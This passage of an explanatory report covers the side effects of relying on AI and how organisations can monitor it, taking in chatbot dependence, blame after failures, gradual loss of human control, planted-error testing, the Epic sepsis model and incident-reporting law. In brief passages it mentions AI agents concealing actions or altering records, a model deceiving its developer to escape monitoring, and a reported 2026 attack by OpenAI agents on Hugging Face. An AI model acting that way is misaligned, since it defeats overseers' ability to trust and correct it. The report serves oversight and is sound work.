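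Lawsuits and polls can't show how often chatbots do harm. Stokel-Walker mentions a survey of over 3,000 Germans in which people who used AI for personal conversation felt more isolated, but isolated people may be more likely to use it that way. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week trial with 981 people. They assigned people to text or voice, and to different kinds of conversation, but these assignments made only small differences. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier at the end, more emotionally dependent on it, and less sociable with other people. But they had chosen how much to use it, and there was no group without a chatbot, so the trial doesn't settle whether heavier use led to these problems or followed from them.

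Other experiments have found that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness about as well as talking to a person, at least briefly. Both results could be true if brief comfort leads some people to put less effort into human company. A trial that assigned some people to use a companion for months and others to go without one would test this much better.

### Who takes the blame, and who admits to using AI

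When an automated system fails, people often blame the person nearest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because the operator takes the blame and so shields the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She developed the idea from accidents such as the 1979 reactor failure at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which the public focused more on the operators' errors than on the design of the systems around them. Bainbridge had already described the job that puts operators in this position as "very boring but very responsible".

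In a more recent case that fits the pattern, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software was not designed to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable, but charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

She had failed at her job, so the case also illustrates the main objection to Elish, that people who are blamed after an accident are sometimes at fault. An experiment published in 2020 by Edmond Awad and colleagues avoids this problem by giving the human and the machine comparable mistakes. Participants read about crashes in cars under shared control. They mostly blamed whichever of the two had made an error, but when both had, they blamed the human more. The scenarios were invented, and juries may reason differently.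 People can also shift blame onto the machine, as when a company uses its algorithm to excuse a decision that its managers made.

People who use AI can also lose trust by saying so. In 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments whose participants included students, managers and investors. Across the scenarios, people trusted someone less if that person disclosed using AI for their work. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a sense that such work is less legitimate. People who kept quiet and were exposed by someone else lost even more trust.

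This effect doesn't depend on the quality of the work, and it gives employees a reason to hide their use of AI. In the 47-country survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 57% said they had done so and presented AI's work as their own. Requiring disclosure may therefore punish honest staff, and an employer who relies on staff to report their AI use will underestimate it. The effect may fade as AI becomes an ordinary tool, since nobody now thinks less of an accountant for using a spreadsheet.

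### Handing over control one reasonable step at a time

The largest possible side effect of trusting AI could occur even if AI made no errors. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose most of their influence over society through many small acts of delegation, each sensible by itself. They reason that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. People can therefore put pressure on an institution by withdrawing their labour, money or cooperation, even where they have no vote.

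If AI does most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will need people less. A company that keeps human staff may lose to one that doesn't, and a state that gets its revenue from AI-run firms has less reason to listen to its citizens. Changes in one part of society could reinforce changes in another, for example if rich companies use AI to shape the laws meant to restrain them. People might see this happening and still be unable to stop it, because anyone who took back control alone would fall behind.

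The hospital is a small-scale example. It might first let AI book appointments, then order supplies, then set staff rotas, then draft its budget. In each case the AI meets the required level and patients benefit. Ten years later the managers still formally run the hospital, but none of them understands its operations well enough to overrule the AI, and switching it off would close the wards. The hospital justified each step by comparing the AI with a person on one task, which left out the value of keeping people who could take over the whole operation.

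Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this could happen if developers learn to make AI systems that reliably and cheaply do what their users want. Users could ask such a system whether they were losing influence and have it defend their interests, much as a shareholder who can't follow a company's accounts can hire an honest accountant who can. If AI fails to do what people want, the problem is the familiar one of untrustworthy systems rather than a separate danger.

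The reply to Greenblatt's objection is that faithful AI helps people in proportion to how much of it they have. A worker whose labour nobody needs may get excellent advice and still have nothing to bargain with. An individual's honest adviser also doesn't solve a problem that requires everyone to act together. The objection is strong against the claim that people would gradually lose power without noticing, but weaker against the claim that most people would lose influence to a few.

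No experiment could test the whole argument, but some of its premises can be checked, such as whether governments become less responsive as they depend less on taxing wages. Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, though political scientists still disagree about what to conclude from them. Kulveit and colleagues are also forecasting what happens when AI is far more widespread than it is today. Most American workers still don't use it regularly for their jobs.

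### How strong is the evidence, and what could people undo?

The table lists the effects by how strong the evidence is that each one exists, strongest first, not by how much harm each does.

| Effect | Best evidence | Does it arise even when the AI is right? | How hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors | Direct comparison of hundreds of models, though only simulations of the harm | No, but shared rankings can still exclude people | Hard if a few suppliers dominate |
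| Learning less | Several randomised trials, each short | Yes | Easy for a learner, hard for a profession |
| Penalty for disclosing AI use | 13 experiments, mostly scenarios | Yes | Likely to fade as habits change |
| Flattery | Two experiments on short-term intentions | No | Easy technically, if developers want to |
| Covert persuasion | One eight-week experiment, with a small effect | Yes, since the arguments may be true | Unknown |
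| Emotional dependence | One four-week trial in which people chose how much to use AI | Yes | Hard for those badly affected |
| Experts losing skills | Two studies that disagree | Yes | Probably easy with practice |
| Misplaced blame | Case studies and scenario experiments | No, it follows a failure | Possible through changes in law |
| Loss of human control | An argument with little direct evidence | Yes | Perhaps impossible |

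When the side effects are ranked by how hard they are to reverse, loss of control moves from last place to first. If it happened as Kulveit and colleagues describe, the people who wanted to reverse it would no longer have the power to. Dependence on a few models comes second, because a hospital or bank can't switch to an independent supplier if none exists. A profession's loss of skill comes third. One doctor can probably regain her skill at spotting adenomas with some weeks of unaided practice, but if a whole generation never learned to work without AI, nobody would be left to teach the next one.

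The effects that would be hardest to undo deserve attention even when the evidence for them is weak. A reasonable response is to start with precautions that take little money or effort, such as regular practice without AI, teaching tools that give hints before answers, and a second AI supplier whose errors differ from the first's. Giving up AI-supported breast screening because of an untested argument that it harms society would sacrifice much more, since the trial evidence for its benefits is much better than the evidence for that harm.

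## What should be monitored, and when should trust be withdrawn?

An organisation's evidence about an AI system starts to go out of date as soon as the system is in use. The supplier may update the model, staff may begin to skim its output, or unexpected side effects may appear. To notice these changes in time, the organisation has to measure the right things from the start and decide beforehand which results would make it rely on the system less.

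### Seven things to count

The hospital with the X-ray program and the booking agent could keep track of both with seven measures:

| Measure | How to collect it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate by type of case | Experts recheck a random sample of each type | Small samples of rare types |
| Acceptance of correct and of incorrect outputs | Log the AI's answer, the person's decision and the eventual outcome | Outcomes that take months to emerge |
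| Share of planted errors caught | Insert known mistakes into the work | Staff who learn to recognise them |
| Staff performance without AI | Have staff work through past cases unaided | Extra effort during a test |
| Dependence on one supplier | Switch the AI off for an hour and list what stops | Advance warning of the test |
| Near misses | Let staff report them without penalty | Changes in willingness to report |
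| Complaints from those affected | Log complaints, and also ask a sample of patients | Patients who don't know that AI was involved |

Acceptance needs two figures, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones, because the overall rate can hide a problem. Suppose the X-ray program is right on 950 scans in 1,000, and the doctor accepts 930 of its correct readings and 40 of its wrong ones. Her overall acceptance rate is 97%. If she later accepts 924 correct readings and 46 wrong ones, the overall rate is still 97%, but she now accepts 92% of the wrong readings, up from 80%. A high acceptance rate is also a poor target. Health Education England's *Moving from trust to appropriate confidence*, guidance for Britain's health service, notes that high confidence in an AI's output is not always desirable and should vary with the case.

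Software can track how much people rely on AI as they work, but it is easy to build badly. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) tested a chatbot that estimated users' trust, mostly from whether they accepted its outputs, and gave a warning when this differed greatly from its estimate of its own trustworthiness. Its designers intended it to respond sooner when more was at stake, but over 144 recorded steps it did not. Its estimate of its own trustworthiness also started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task. Ding and colleagues conclude that such a system should work from the underlying evidence, not from the difference between two scores.

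An error count means little without a count of the work done. Twelve misdirected emails in a month is an error rate of 1 in 1,000 if the agent sent 12,000 emails, but 1 in 100 if it sent 1,200. Pan and colleagues therefore use stories of AI failures to learn about causes, but won't calculate failure rates from them unless someone has recorded the exposure, such as miles driven or hours worked.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they give earlier warning. NASA has collected confidential reports of them from American pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Complaints can reveal errors that staff never see. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case Pan and colleagues cite, the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and he took the airline to a Canadian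 tribunal and won. Other passengers may have been misinformed without finding out.

### Planting errors

Many airports have long tested baggage screeners by inserting false images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, a method called *threat image projection*. Afterwards, the machine shows the screener that the image was false, whether or not she caught it, and adds the result to her record. Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment applied the same idea to programmers.

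Planted errors can also keep people alert. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 in 100 did. A hospital that plants errors may therefore improve the checking it is trying to measure, and the catch rate may fall if it stops planting them.

The method covers only the mistakes that someone thought to plant, and it tests only one part of a larger process. In 2015, American news outlets reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Some had carried the items on their bodies, a weakness that testing screeners with false X-ray images could not have revealed. Planted errors must also look real, or reviewers will learn to spot only the fakes.

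Planting errors also has ethical limits. A false tumour in a real patient's scan could end up in her medical record, so the hospital should use invented patients and remove them before anyone acts on the results. If the clerk misses a planted error in an email, the system must hold the email back. Staff should know that the hospital runs such tests, though not when. Each test also takes time from real work, which limits how many errors a hospital can plant.

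### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose the clerk who reads the booking agent's emails used to catch 60% of planted errors, and the hospital wants to know whether she now catches only 40%. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size. If p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates and p̄ is their average, the number of planted errors it needs in each period is

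n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

which comes to about 97. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take about 390, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample.

The clerk reads 50 emails a day. If one email a day contains a planted error, she will need more than four months to read 97 of these planted errors. Ten clerks could read 97 in two weeks, but the result would be an average across them and could hide one clerk who catches almost nothing.

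It is often easier to check whether someone meets a fixed standard. The clerk needs to catch 90% of wrong addresses, and 20 planted errors are enough to expose a large shortfall. She has a 4% chance of missing five or more of them if she catches 90% of errors, and a 95% chance if she catches 60%.

### The sepsis model

One of the best-documented failures of monitoring involves software from Epic Systems, an American company that supplies hospitals with electronic medical records. Its sepsis model scores patients for the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. Epic reported that the model scored a patient with sepsis above one without it in 76% to 83% of comparisons. (Guessing would achieve 50%.)

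In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the Epic sepsis model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model scored the one with sepsis higher 63% of the time. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, it flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of the sepsis cases it caught, and it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

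Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as Epic advises customers to do. Changing the alert threshold would have traded missed cases against false alarms but could not have raised the 63%, though retraining the model on local patients might have. A hospital that relied on Epic's figure would still have expected far better results than Michigan got, and many hospitals had the records they needed to check the figure on their own patients.

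Part of the problem was that the model used signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as orders for antibiotics. A second Michigan study, published in 2024, found that the model ranked patients correctly 62% of the time before they met the criteria for sepsis, and only 53% of the time before doctors had ordered a blood culture. A prediction is of little use to a doctor who already suspects sepsis, however accurate it looks in a summary.

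Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022. The new version used a more standard definition of sepsis and relied less on antibiotic orders, and Epic recommended that hospitals train it on their own data. Since 2025, American rules have required suppliers of certified medical-records software to tell hospitals how they validated such tools, although within a year the government proposed dropping this requirement. A hospital still has to test the new version on its own patients, because neither the overhaul nor the disclosure rule shows how well the model works for them.

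### Triggers set in advance

Michigan's main hospital had already switched off the sepsis alerts in April 2020, when the pandemic changed its mix of patients and the model began raising too many false alarms. Staff noticed the problem because the alarms interrupted them. An increase in missed cases would have been much harder to notice, because a missed case sets off no alarm.

People also judge failures badly in the moment. They may abandon a good system after one vivid mistake, as in the experiments on algorithm aversion, or explain away a run of failures because switching back would be a nuisance. Rules written beforehand guard against both. For the booking agent, they might be:

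| Result | Response | What restores the agent's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| The clerk misses five or more of 20 planted errors in two tests running | A second clerk also reads the emails | The clerk passes two tests running |
| The supplier changes the model | The agent drafts emails but sends none | The new version passes a test on past bookings |
| Misdirected emails are clearly above 1 in 1,000 | Staff take back the affected clinics' bookings | The agent addresses 3,000 supervised emails correctly |
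| The agent hides an action or alters a record | The hospital suspends it at once | The supplier finds and fixes the cause, and outside testers can't reproduce it |

The first rule requires two failures because repeated testing produces false alarms. A clerk who really catches 90% would fail at least one monthly test in a year about 41% of the time, but two in a row only about 2% of the time. A clerk who catches 60% would fail both of the first two tests about 90% of the time.

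One concealed action is enough to suspend the agent, although one misdirected email is not. The hospital can measure how often the agent makes honest mistakes, but those measurements become unreliable if the agent hides its actions.

Regaining permissions should usually take more evidence than losing them, because the hospital now has a specific reason for doubt. The agent can get its permissions back in steps, starting with the clinics where a mistake would do the least harm. The figure of 3,000 emails comes from the rule of three.

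A trigger that suspends an AI too easily can also harm patients. In the Swedish trial, breast screening with AI found about 140 more cancers per 100,000 women, so a programme that screens 100,000 women a year would find about 12 fewer cancers if it suspended the AI for a month. If the problem is confined to one machine or one clinic, it makes more sense to withdraw the AI only there.

AI developers also use triggers. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on a model called Astra after it reached a threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. This trigger responded to what the model could do, before it had done any harm. But OpenAI both set the threshold and judged when the model had crossed it, whereas a hospital can give that job to someone who doesn't run the booking system.

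### Practising the fallback

Staff can take work back from an AI only if they still know how to do it. Airlines face the same problem with autopilots. In 2013 the FAA urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often in suitable conditions, such as when the workload was light. Pilots also practise handling failures in simulators, because doing so with passengers on board would be unsafe.

It matters which skills people practise. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. Their manual control had held up fairly well, though they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a moving map and recognising when an instrument had failed. A doctor who spends an hour a month reading easy scans unaided may likewise still be able to spot tumours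 but lose the habit of asking what else could explain a shadow.

Encouraging staff to practise may not be enough. In 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA was poorly placed to tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. The hospital should therefore record how often its staff practise and how well they do. Staff can do most of this practice on past scans, so that no patient gets worse care. The hospital could also have each clinic make its own appointments, without the booking agent, one morning a month. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests starting these records before the AI arrives, because without a baseline nobody can tell whether skills have declined.

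### What developers must report

No hospital can see whether others are having the same trouble, so regulators require some developers to report serious incidents. The main duties in the European Union and California are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, which reproduces part of the EU AI Act, and California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53:

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 |
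|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days |
| Urgent cases | 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | The national market surveillance authority | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |

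The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the EU definition of a serious incident, which also covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper adds that companies have criticised many of the definition's terms as vague. According to Hunton, another law firm, the European Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and downtime as possible malfunctions. Providers must report these only if they lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms.

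Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists the EU duty as in force since 2 August 2026. But the duty probably binds few companies yet, because the rules for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so a tumour that the X-ray program missed would fall under the separate rules for devices.

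The July amendments to the Act did not delay the separate timetable for general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, developers of the most capable models have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and must then provide updates every four weeks until the problem is resolved.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, had its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials found the attack did not meet the reporting threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater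 risk of catastrophe. A near miss can therefore go unreported even when it involves hundreds of agents.

The public learned of the attack because the companies chose to disclose it. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). That paper argues for stronger duties to share such information, as does *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, which notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. OpenAI itself has asked for a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's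 next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

Hospitals and other users will learn little from the reports developers file under California's SB 53. It exempts the reports from the state's public records law and requires only a yearly summary without names, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage developers to be frank, as it does pilots. But NASA publishes the reports pilots send it, with identifying details removed, so that other crews can learn from them.

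Voluntary databases fill part of the gap. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI, mostly from the press, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that searches news stories automatically. The European Commission wants its own reporting scheme to fit with the OECD's. A hospital can use these collections to learn what kinds of failure to plan for, but not how common those failures are, because the collections depend on what journalists notice and leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong.

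A regulator could require suppliers to report a system's failures and how much people use it. It could then compare hospitals and spot a fault that appears once or twice in each. It could also find out how many hospitals depend on the same underlying model. In the cases it supervises directly, the EU's AI Office may order a company to give access to its systems and preserve data, under powers the EU added in July.

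### Effects that nobody listed

A list of measures can't include effects that no one has imagined, so the best protection against them is a comparison group. The hospital could introduce the booking agent on a few randomly chosen wards at a time. Until every ward has the agent, the hospital can compare wards with and without it on anything it records, including outcomes it only later thinks to check. It might find that nurses on wards with the agent leave their jobs sooner, or that elderly patients there miss more appointments.

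A broad search also turns up coincidences. If the hospital compares 40 outcomes and the agent has affected none of them, about two will still look significant at the 5% level. The hospital should check any surprising result on the next group of wards before attributing it to the agent.

Some effects will not appear in the records, so someone has to ask about them. Open questions help, such as what staff now do differently and what they have stopped doing. Workarounds are especially informative. The factory operators who secretly switched their plant to manual control at night had found a training problem that their managers had missed.

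### When people are judged by the measure

A measure often becomes less reliable once people's pay or reputation depends on it, a tendency known as *Goodhart's law*. After the government told English hospitals to deal with emergency patients within four hours, an unusual number of patients left the department in the last few minutes before the limit. Later research linked the target to shorter waits and fewer deaths, but a manager who looked only at the share of patients dealt with in time would have overestimated the improvement.

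Monitoring of AI can have the same problem. A clerk who stops every second email without reading it will catch half of the planted errors, so the hospital must also count her false alarms. A ward that has to reduce its near misses can lower the recorded number by reporting fewer of them.

The hospital can make this harder by changing the planted errors regularly and having someone outside the department check a sample of results. It should also keep some measures out of performance reviews, including near-miss reports, which depend on people volunteering bad news about their own work.
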